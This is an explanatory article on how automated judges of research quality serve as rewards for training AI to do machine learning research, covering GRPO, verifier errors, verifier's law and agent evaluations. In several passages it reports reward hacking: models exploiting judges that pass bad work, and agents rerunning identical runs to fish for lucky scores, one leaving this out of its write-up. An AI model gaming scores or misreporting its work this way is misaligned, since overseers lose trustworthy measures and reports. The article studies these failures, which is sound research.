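# Automated judges of research quality as a training signal for AI research

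## How a judge's score trains a model

An automated judge of research scores a piece of scientific work without a human reading it. The judge may be a short program that runs some code and compares the output with a known answer, a neural network trained on past reviews to grade papers as experts do, or a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a reviewer. Developers of AI systems use judges to compare finished models and also in training, where the quality of the judge matters most. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, a judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Whether this method can teach a model to do machine learning research, rather than to solve set exercises, depends a good deal on whether anyone can build a judge that scores research well.

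So far developers have applied the method most heavily to mathematics and programming. The main reason, according to the policy researcher Toner in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, is that a program can grade answers in both fields at scale, so the amount of training depends on computing power rather than human graders' time. A reward from a reliable automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. The check might be an answer key or a unit test, which runs a program on an input whose correct output the tester already knows.

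Toner points out that being easy to verify is different from having a definite answer. Whether a proposed chemical synthesis works has a definite answer, but somebody has to run the reaction to find out. A request for a poem that meets a list of constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy. Much of machine learning research is like the chemistry example. Whether a new training method lowers a model's error has a definite answer, but finding it usually means training a model.

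### From scores to a changed model

A common form of the method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of it in four steps. The model writes several independent attempts at the same task. The judge scores each attempt. The training program subtracts the group's average from every score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Then it adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the quantity that drives the adjustment is

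$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Researchers call $A_i$ the advantage. Earlier algorithms trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate the expected score on each task. The group average replaces that second model. In *DeepSeekMath*, each group held 64 attempts at one question, and training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

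An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. A model writes four proposals, A to D, for improving some other model, and their true gains are 4, 1, 0 and -1. The average is 1, so the scores relative to the average are 3, 0, -1 and -2. (The example leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which rescales these numbers but keeps their order and signs.) Here is what happens under three faulty judges:

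| Judge | A | B | C | D | Relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true gains | 4 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 3, 0, -1, -2 |
| Adds 5 to every score | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3, 0, -1, -2 |
| Swaps A and B | 1 | 4 | 0 | -1 | 0, 3, -1, -2 |
| Swaps C and D | 4 | 1 | -1 | 0 | 3, 0, -2, -1 |

The judge that adds 5 is far off on every proposal but does no harm, because the subtraction removes the constant. The judge that swaps A and B scores C and D correctly, and its average error is only 1.5, but it trains the model to write proposals like B, which is worth a quarter as much as A, and neither encourages nor discourages proposals like A. For training, then, how a judge ranks the attempts matters more than how close its scores are to the true ones.

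Two measures of ranking are common in this field. Pairwise accuracy is how often a judge picks the better of two items, and guessing gives 50%. Spearman correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For $n$ items without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The judge that swaps A and B gets five of the six pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 83%, and has a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The judge that swaps C and D scores the same on both measures, but it still trains the model toward the best proposal. So a high score on either measure doesn't show whether the mistakes are at the top of the ranking, where they do the most harm.

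A real judge can be far from perfect and still be useful. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with almost exactly this scheme, using groups of eight research proposals, a language model to predict each proposal's gain, and subtraction of the group average. On standard language models, which generate text one token at a time, their judge picked the better of two proposals 61% to 69% of the time. The model trained on its scores still learned to write better proposals, as real training runs confirmed. This held while the researchers kept giving the judge new experimental results.

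The size of the gaps between scores also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge with a perfect ranking can train a model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model is likely to write. In the example, a judge that returned 0.04, 0.01, 0 and -0.01 would have the order right but push the model only a hundredth as hard. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation widens the gaps again, but it also magnifies any random error in the scores. If a judge passes every attempt in a group, or fails every one, all the relative scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Razin and colleagues also show that the spread depends on which model is being trained, since the same judge can separate one model's outputs well and another's hardly at all.

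Three more properties of the procedure matter especially for research. First, each attempt is compared only with other attempts at the same task, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so when all the proposals in a group would make things worse, the least bad one still gets a positive score. Second, the procedure can only reinforce what the model already produces occasionally. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a kind of solution that starts with zero probability stays there, whatever the judge does. Third, in the simplest form of GRPO, one score applies to every word of an attempt. If the attempt is a whole research project, a good final score rewards the careless steps along with the careful ones, which is a reason to have judges score each stage separately.

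### Passing bad work and failing good work

Many judges return only a pass or a fail. Such a judge can pass bad work, a false positive, or fail good work, a false negative. Suppose it passes 30% of bad attempts and fails 20% of good ones. Good attempts then pass 80% of the time and bad ones 30%, so a good attempt scores 0.5 more on average, where a perfect judge would put a full point between them. This difference has the name Youden's index, or $J$:

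$$J = 1 - (\text{false-positive rate}) - (\text{false-negative rate})$$

Subtracting the group average removes the 30% that even bad work receives, just as it removed the added 5, and leaves a signal of strength $J$. Rad and colleagues derive from this that the model learns when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero, and gets steadily worse when $J$ is negative. Their theory also predicts that, as long as $J$ is positive, the judge's errors slow the learning without changing where it ends. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python under randomly corrupted scores, the boundary between improving and getting worse was at zero, as predicted.

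On this account, false positives and false negatives harm training equally, but in practice false positives do more harm. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report from the same experiments that with $J$ at 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean judge. That gap is modest, and the errors were random. The gap is far larger when a judge's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

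Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such patterns on purpose. They trained models on long sums of decimals, where a program can always compute the true answer, using a judge with one fault at a time. When the judge failed correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and still learned arithmetic, with some delay. When the judge passed wrong answers that were close to the right one, nearly every attempt was passing by about step 50. The differences in score within each group vanished, and learning stalled. When the judge passed anything that contained the word "python", the model started writing imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, final accuracy in that run was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a judge without planted faults.

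The asymmetry comes from how the model can respond to each error. If a judge fails some good work, the model can usually find another form of good work that passes, so the reward still goes to quality. If a judge passes some recognisable kind of bad work, that work is often easier to produce than good work and earns just as much. Training then reinforces it, and once it fills the group, the scores no longer differ and training cannot favour good work. But if false negatives cover a whole domain, the model cannot find a form of good work that passes, and Gupta and Joshi record a plateau in that case too. A judge of research that failed every paper of an unfamiliar kind would have this fault.

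A false positive damages training when the model can learn to trigger it at will, but training can tolerate others. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups in a programming task. Average performance late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, though the confidence interval allows a loss of nearly three. They caution that their experiments cannot settle whether false positives are worse in general. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring gaps in a set of programming tests. The gaps raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, while performance on fresh problems differed by less than a margin fixed in advance.

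Unfortunately, language models, the judges most suited to research, mostly err by passing bad work. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by failing good work, because they miss unusual ways of writing the right answer. On the same set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, against 16.2% and 33.6% for a language model. There are exceptions (one trained scoring model failed 39.2% of correct answers and passed only 2.0% of corrupted ones), but the tendency to pass bad work can be extreme. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public tests caught 82–91% of faulty programs, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. Its $J$ was therefore at most 0.13, even though nearly all the answers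 it rejected were wrong.

A developer may not notice any of this from the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that observations made during training are in general not enough to detect the errors a judge accepts. The reward can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

### What there is to judge in a research project

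A judge has at least six things to check in a machine learning project, compared with one in a mathematics exercise, and it can check some of the six much more reliably than others.

| Stage | What a judge would have to check | What the check can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Would the answer matter, and has anyone already published it? | A search of the literature; expert opinion; later influence |
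| Designing an experiment | Would the result settle the question? Is the comparison fair? | Criteria for a sound design; the outcome, once known |
| Coding | Does the program do what the plan describes? | Unit tests; a reading of the code |
| Running | Did the run finish, and is the gain larger than chance variation? | A measured score on data kept out of training; repeat runs |
| Interpreting | Does the evidence support the claim over rival explanations? | Re-analysis; further experiments |
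| Writing up | Does the paper match the results, and do its citations support it? | The experiment's records; the cited papers |

Other authors divide the process differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) also lists six stages but makes literature review a separate one, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists eight. However the process is divided, the reliable checks are mostly in the middle stages. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds the strongest signal at coding and execution, where a check can be whether a program works or a number measured on held-out data. It reports that checking citations is feasible in principle but not yet reliable.

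Experiment design shows why the earlier stages are harder to judge. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) lists what a plan should specify: objectives, evaluation settings, datasets, comparison methods, criteria and any additional analyses. A judge can check fairly easily that all of these are present, but deciding whether together they would answer the research question takes judgement, because a complete plan can still test the wrong thing. In a real project, early mistakes also affect later stages, so a researcher who chose a poor question can write flawless code and get a correct but useless result. The same paper avoids this by giving models a clean starting point at each stage.

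In open-ended research, the researcher must also choose the question, the method and what counts as success. Much of the research in tests of AI systems is narrower, because the test's designer has set the goal and supplied the measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and had the papers' original authors grade the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases are few, but the agents failed where the table is least useful to a judge.

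AI research also differs by aim. Capability research makes AI systems more able, such as by finding a training method that reaches the same error with less computation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, such as by studying whether a model conceals its mistakes from its user. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully serves its users' intentions and also makes it a more capable assistant.

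## The argument that research lacks a judge

The idea that a good judge would let models learn to do research rests on five claims:

1. Models improve quickly at tasks that a judge can score cheaply and reliably.
2. Agents, which are language models that run programs and use other tools over many steps, can now do the engineering in a research project but fail at its open-ended parts.
3. They fail because those parts have no reliable score to train on.
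4. Developers can build a judge of those parts that stays accurate when a model trains against it.
5. What a model learns from such a judge carries over to new research problems.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* makes a short version of the argument, suggesting that a reliable verifier of AI research "could drive quick progress using reinforcement learning". There is fairly strong evidence that learning is faster when results are easy to score. The evidence on what agents can do is also good, though it goes out of date quickly. The claim about why agents fail is weaker, because the same tests that show the failures point to several causes, some of which have little to do with judges.

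### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the best-known version of the claim about easy scoring in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

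Wei's verifier's law says that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, and open-ended machine learning research has trouble with all of them:

| Condition | What Wei requires | How open-ended machine learning research compares |
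|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Experts often disagree about the same paper |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Testing a training method takes hours or days |
| Scalable to verify | A judge can check many solutions at once | Every test occupies expensive processors |
| Low noise | The score follows the quality of the solution closely | Chance variation between runs can look like an improvement |
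| Continuous reward | Ranking many solutions to one problem is easy | A measured gain ranks methods, but no such number ranks research questions |

More computing power can provide speed and parallel checks, up to a point, but it can't make experts agree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A judge trained to imitate such reviews would learn from very noisy labels.

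Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties in the table would struggle to become popular. Benchmark results therefore come almost entirely from easily checked tasks, so they can't show how much more slowly models improve at tasks that are hard to check.

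The mechanism behind the law is more convincing than the record. When checks are fast and accurate, a developer can make many training updates, each carrying a lot of information about what worked.

Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them automatically and keeps improving the ones that score well. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one, meets all five conditions. Wei points out that AlphaEvolve only has to solve the problem it is given, since solving a single open problem can be valuable on its own. Its successes are good evidence of what automatic scoring can do, but they don't show whether skill at one research problem carries over to the next.

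Verifiability also depends partly on preparation, because someone first has to write the answer key or the tests. People who want to build a judge of research hope to do similar preparation for experiments and papers.

"Proportional" is probably too strong. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, the agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives two more figures from the same report, 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. Code is usually easier to test automatically than a piece of communication, so the law alone would suggest that agents do better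 at coding than at communication. These figures suggest that verifiability is only one of the things that matter, but they don't refute the law, because the tasks differ in difficulty and researchers choose which ones to hand over.

### What agents can and cannot do

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the two-paper study described earlier, calls its method a shadow evaluation. The method is an alternative to sending AI-written papers to blind peer review, where a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. The original papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The graders had spent months on the same questions.

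One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on model use and additional credit for processors. The graders gave the two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

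The engineering went better than expected. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both graders recognised approaches they had tried themselves early on.

The agents ran into trouble when they first tested those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial data and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

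The graders knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. The study's lead researchers also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study from AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design. But the grades weren't borderline, and a repeat of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, although that agent did find and use real data.

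*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI that uses a measurement instead of graders. An agent must invent a way to further train a language model that beats a strong existing method. Epoch compares the gain with that of self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one specialised processor) and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

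On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its method also slowed training considerably, and adjusting for that, Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. The agents were already exploiting noise in the measurement, and using measured results as rewards would reinforce the habit unless the judge caught it.

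*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on smaller projects. It took five papers that had won recognition at AI conferences in 2025 and kept each paper's data, scoring programs and comparison methods, but removed the new method the paper proposed. The agent had to devise a method that beat the existing ones, within 12 hours and $10 of model use. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks on average.

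The one success was mixed. The task was to explain a model's predictions about data that change over time. On one of its two measures, the agent scored 0.589, well above the withheld method's 0.463. On the other, it scored 0.525, below even the existing method's 0.573. The agent's average still beat the paper's, so agents can do work at this level, but in these tests they very rarely did.

GPT-5 is much older than the models in the other two tests, and agents have kept improving. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) relays a caveat from OpenAI's report that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

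According to the report, OpenAI's researchers on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea for GPT-6 Astra to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lack research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments before the results are known.

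Agents clearly do better at engineering than at open-ended research, but the division is less sharp than the argument assumes. Their engineering was good enough in the shadow evaluations but often failed in ResearchGym. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest (Amdahl's law), so the open-ended failures matter even if the engineering keeps improving.

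### Whether a missing score explains the failures

In two of these three tests, the agents had a score and still failed. InnovationEval set a numerical target, and ResearchGym let the agent run the scoring program at any time. Agents do better in some other tests of this kind, such as TasteVal, where the problem and the score are fixed in advance and the best model passes the expert baseline. But if the lack of a score were the whole problem, supplying one should have helped more in InnovationEval and ResearchGym.

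A defender can answer that the argument concerns scores given during training. A model that first sees a score mid-project may not know what to do with it, whereas a model trained on thousands of scored projects would have learned which responses raise it. The shadow evaluations fit this answer quite well. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every one over fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A model trained on that reviewer's verdicts might have learned that adding caveats doesn't make up for a weak experiment.

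Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewer could recognise a good one or would reject everything. If it rejected everything, it would provide no training signal. Another reviewing tool available to the agents recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Training on that tool's verdicts would have rewarded work that experts rejected outright.

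A score can also be useless for training because it takes too much compute to produce. At 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, a group of eight attempts, the size that Lin and colleagues used for research proposals, would take 24,000 GPU-hours for one round of training on one question. InnovationEval's measurement may be sound, but it falls far short of Wei's conditions on speed and scale. For work like this, it is more accurate to say that developers lack a score that takes little enough compute to use in training.

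Of the explanations that compete with the missing score, the simplest is that the agents had too little time or money. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this by resuming the best run on each task with another 12 hours and another $10. The results didn't improve, and most of the extra time went on retries. In the shadow evaluations, both main runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The human researchers had used far more computing power over several months, so a better agent might well need more, but the agents in these tests couldn't make good use of what they had.

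In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle for the agents than finding one. They tested this by giving the agent a short description of the withheld method's central idea. On a task about processing text from materials science, the run with this hint reached 83% of the withheld method's score, compared with 49% for the best of three ordinary runs, but it still scored below the existing methods. On a reinforcement-learning task, the hint described a program that would generate artificial experience for training. The agent's plan showed that it understood the idea, but its program never generated anything, and it scored about 71, compared with roughly 4,100 for the withheld method.

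Newer models had a similar problem in InnovationEval. By the time Owen and Bye published, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after some bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. These agents had a proven idea and still fell short, which suggests that a judge of ideas would not be enough.

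*ResearchGym* also lists impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses as failures. One agent started three experiments in parallel, saw empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Another sent more than 55 messages checking on a training run without noticing that it had stalled. These are failures of project management, and a model might learn to avoid them from any long task with a checkable outcome, such as building a large program. If so, developers could fix a good part of the problem without a judge of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* offers another explanation for the poor use of time, that models have little sense of how much an agent can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people.

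Limited memory also contributes. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a project lasting days the agent has to keep replacing its record with summaries. In the shadow evaluations, the agents acknowledged rules on exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both final papers exceeded the page limit. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that progress usually stopped after about nine hours, which they connect to the build-up of text. A better score wouldn't enlarge a model's memory, though training on long projects might teach it what to keep.

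The similarity of the agents' ideas is a more serious problem for the argument. In more than 20 runs on one ResearchGym task, which asked for a model that could learn new categories without forgetting old ones, every proposed method followed the same template under a different name. Reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already produces, so if no attempt in a group contains a really different idea, even a perfect judge can only pick the best version of the usual one.

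There is also evidence that research lacks a usable score partly because models have been weak. One researcher gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two players argue over which digit an image shows by revealing single pixels to a small classifier that sees only six of them. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But grading the attempts against a list of 14 requirements showed that models had been improving steadily since GPT-3.5.

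In 2023 the same list would have been nearly useless for training, because almost all attempts were so poor that they would have received the same low score. Once models began to produce partly working versions, the list separated better attempts from worse ones. Some research tasks that look impossible to score today may therefore become scorable as models improve, even if judging methods do not. However, this example is a single task with a published answer. The person who wrote the 14 requirements knew what a correct solution looked like, and nobody can write such a list for a question that is still open.

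Training experiments provide the most direct support for the claim about missing scores. Lin and colleagues trained a model on predicted gains, and its proposals improved, so a score for one open-ended stage can help with that stage. No comparable experiment has yet covered a whole project. The missing score is probably one of several causes of the failures, and a developer who supplied it would still have to deal with agents' difficulty in carrying out ideas and managing long projects.

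### Theories that take decades to test

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that any judge could score the most important research when it appears. In 1543 Copernicus's model, with the planets on circular orbits around the sun, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's earth-centred model, which had been corrected for centuries. It wasn't simpler either, because Copernicus rejected one of Ptolemy's devices and had to add extra circles to replace it. His model did explain naturally why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but so did Tycho Brahe's, in which the sun circles the earth and the planets circle the sun. Decisive evidence against Brahe's model, a slight shift in a star's apparent position as the earth moves, came only in 1838. A judge that scored theories on accuracy in 1543 would have ranked Copernicus below Ptolemy, and training on its scores would have pushed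 an AI model away from the better line of research.

Patel's other example is harder to answer. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, by 43 arcseconds a century, so astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. The reasoning was much the same in both cases, so a judge grading the reasoning would have had to give both proposals about the same mark.

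The usual reply is that machine learning experiments finish in hours or days. A ResearchGym project can run on one processor within a day, and Wei says fast iteration is why the digital world progresses faster than the physical one. The reply seems right for claims such as "this method lowers the error of a model of this size", which make up much of machine learning research. Patel is writing about big conceptual breakthroughs, so even if he is correct, a judge could be very useful for ordinary research.

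But a quick experiment settles only the claim it tests. Whether a line of research is worth continuing may depend on methods nobody has invented yet. Patel observes that astronomers made progress long before 1838 by using judgement that nobody can describe well enough to turn into a reward. Patel also observes that science has needed people who stubbornly pursued unpopular programmes for decades. Training many copies of a model against one judge would tend to make them all give up on the same programmes.

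Machine learning researchers face a smaller version of the Vulcan problem whenever a promising method fails its first test, because the fault may lie in the method or in the test. The agent that discarded six approaches in 14 hours got each result quickly, but it had no good way to tell which approaches deserved a better experiment.

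## Using the experiment's own result as the reward

The most direct way to judge a research idea is to try it. A program implements the idea, runs the experiment and measures the result, such as the trained model's error, its accuracy on a test or the time it took to train. That number becomes the reward, which researchers call an execution reward. No language model grades the write-up, so a model can't raise its score by writing more persuasively. But running an experiment takes far more resources than checking a sum, and the measured result can still be misleading.

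### Searching and training on measured results

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether language models could learn from execution reward on two problems. The first was to speed up the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter language model, and the second was to improve on GRPO as a way of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve MATH problems. A model called the ideator read the existing code and proposed changes in ordinary language, anything from a new numerical setting to a new architecture.

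Three programs turned each proposal into a score. The implementer had a language model write the code changes, ten versions at a time, and kept the first that fitted the existing code. The scheduler found free processors, and the worker ran the experiment and uploaded the results. On the pretraining problem, every run had 25 minutes, and the reward was one divided by the final loss, which is the model's error in predicting text kept out of training. On the GRPO problem, the reward was accuracy on validation problems. A proposal whose code failed scored zero.

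Si and colleagues used these scores in two ways. In evolutionary search, the ideator itself never changes. It sees earlier proposals and their scores, then writes some variants of the successful ones and some deliberately different proposals. Ten rounds of this produced large gains:

| Problem | Starting code | Best from search | Best human solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
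| Pretraining (minutes to a target loss) | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human solution to the first problem came from a student in a Stanford graduate course. The human solution to the second came from a public contest that attracts specialists, and it was more than nine times faster than the search's best solution. The 69.4% result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which removed two standard corrections from GRPO and then closely tuned the numerical settings. Of the three models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on.

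The other use was reinforcement learning, which changed only the parameters of the ideator, in this case Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each group held 256 proposals for the GRPO problem or 128 for the pretraining problem. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the GRPO problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the pretraining problem, but the reward of the best proposal in each round showed no upward trend. In the pretraining run, the number of proposals that made one of two simple changes, replacing one normalisation method with another or averaging saved copies of the model, rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end.

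The zero reward for failed code probably explains much of this. Proposals that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and Si and colleagues suspect that they were more complex. Training therefore favoured short reasoning and simple changes that reliably ran. The entire rise in average reward may have come from more proposals running. The unchanged pretraining code had a loss of 3.255, which would earn a reward of 0.307, so the average proposal still scored lower than the unchanged code would have. If every working proposal had merely matched that code, the whole gain could be explained by the share of proposals that ran rising from 63% to 80%.

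This is a poor fit for research, where one excellent result can be worth more than a hundred safe ones. Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition, but saw no clear gains. The collapse may still be avoidable. Lin and colleagues trained on 40 tasks, rewarding predicted gains and adding a bonus for less common kinds of change. This improved the best of every four proposals as well as the average. Si and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, so their experiment can't show whether a model would apply what it learned to a new problem.

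### Imitating successes and reading the score

Developers can also use measured results to choose which work a model should imitate. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) built a pipeline that also generates the research tasks. GPT-5 listed 1,000 topics and proposed a task for each, and the pipeline looked for a public dataset to match each task. GPT-5 then wrote starting code and a scoring program, and repaired or rewrote them until an attempt ran from beginning to end. This left 555 working tasks.

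GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, producing about 34,000 records of its work. Filtering these by score and length left 17,000, which smaller Qwen models learned to imitate. Keeping only the attempts that beat the starting code worked better than a looser filter. On MLGym, a set of machine learning research tasks, the average scores of models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9%, respectively. The largest model improved from 0.126 to 0.420 on another set, MLAgentBench, though its scores there varied a lot between repeats.

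So some of what the models learned carries over to tasks outside the training set. The pipeline also addresses the shortage of research tasks that come with a score. But GPT-5 never beat the starting code on 195 of the 555 tasks, and the smaller models learn nothing from those tasks because the filter keeps only successes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation doesn't directly train exploration or novelty, and they suggest reinforcement learning on the same tasks as the next step.

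An agent can also read the results and decide what to do next, with no change to its own parameters. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent has ten hours and one processor to improve a small language model's score on a given benchmark. The system supplies tools and written procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. Across four small models and seven benchmarks, an agent running GPT-5.4 reached an average score of 26.94 with the system, compared with 23.21 when it had only a command line. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average rose from 12.13 to 19.58. The developers' own instruction-trained versions of the same small models averaged 51.14.

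Both sets of agents could measure their results, so the difference came from the procedures. On one of the small models, removing only the training tools lowered the score from 32.6 to 20.2, which was below the score with the plain command line. This supports the earlier point that a score alone doesn't make up for poor project management.

### The cost of running every experiment

Lin and colleagues calculated what reinforcement learning would cost with somewhat larger experiments. Training a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. Suppose that training the ideator takes 100 updates, that each update uses 32 research situations, and that the ideator writes eight proposals for each:

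$$100 \times 32 \times 8 = 25{,}600 \text{ experiments}$$

$$25{,}600 \times 45 = 1{,}152{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At their price of $14.208 per GPU-hour, the experiments would cost about $16.4 million. That assumes 45 GPU-hours per experiment, which is on the high side for their tasks. The 300 experiments they ran to collect data averaged about 14 GPU-hours each, and at that rate the total would be about $5.1 million. Si and colleagues could afford real execution because their experiments were tiny. Their whole pretraining run used at most about 29,000 GPU-hours.

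A large AI company could pay 16 million dollars, but a 486-million-parameter model is very small by commercial standards. At the same hourly price, 25,600 experiments would cost more than a billion dollars if each took 3,000 GPU-hours, the allowance in Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

Time is a separate limit. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) points out that when the reward comes from running experiments, training can go no faster than the experiments do. More processors allow more experiments at once, but in the usual procedure the model still has to wait for a round's results before it can learn from them. The 68 rounds in the pretraining run need at least 28 hours with 25-minute experiments, and would need well over a year if each experiment took a week. Lin and colleagues avoided most of the expense by training on predicted gains.

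### Why a measured result can mislead

Even a correctly measured result can be a misleading reward, because training uses it to judge the idea, and the result also depends on luck, the code and the test conditions.

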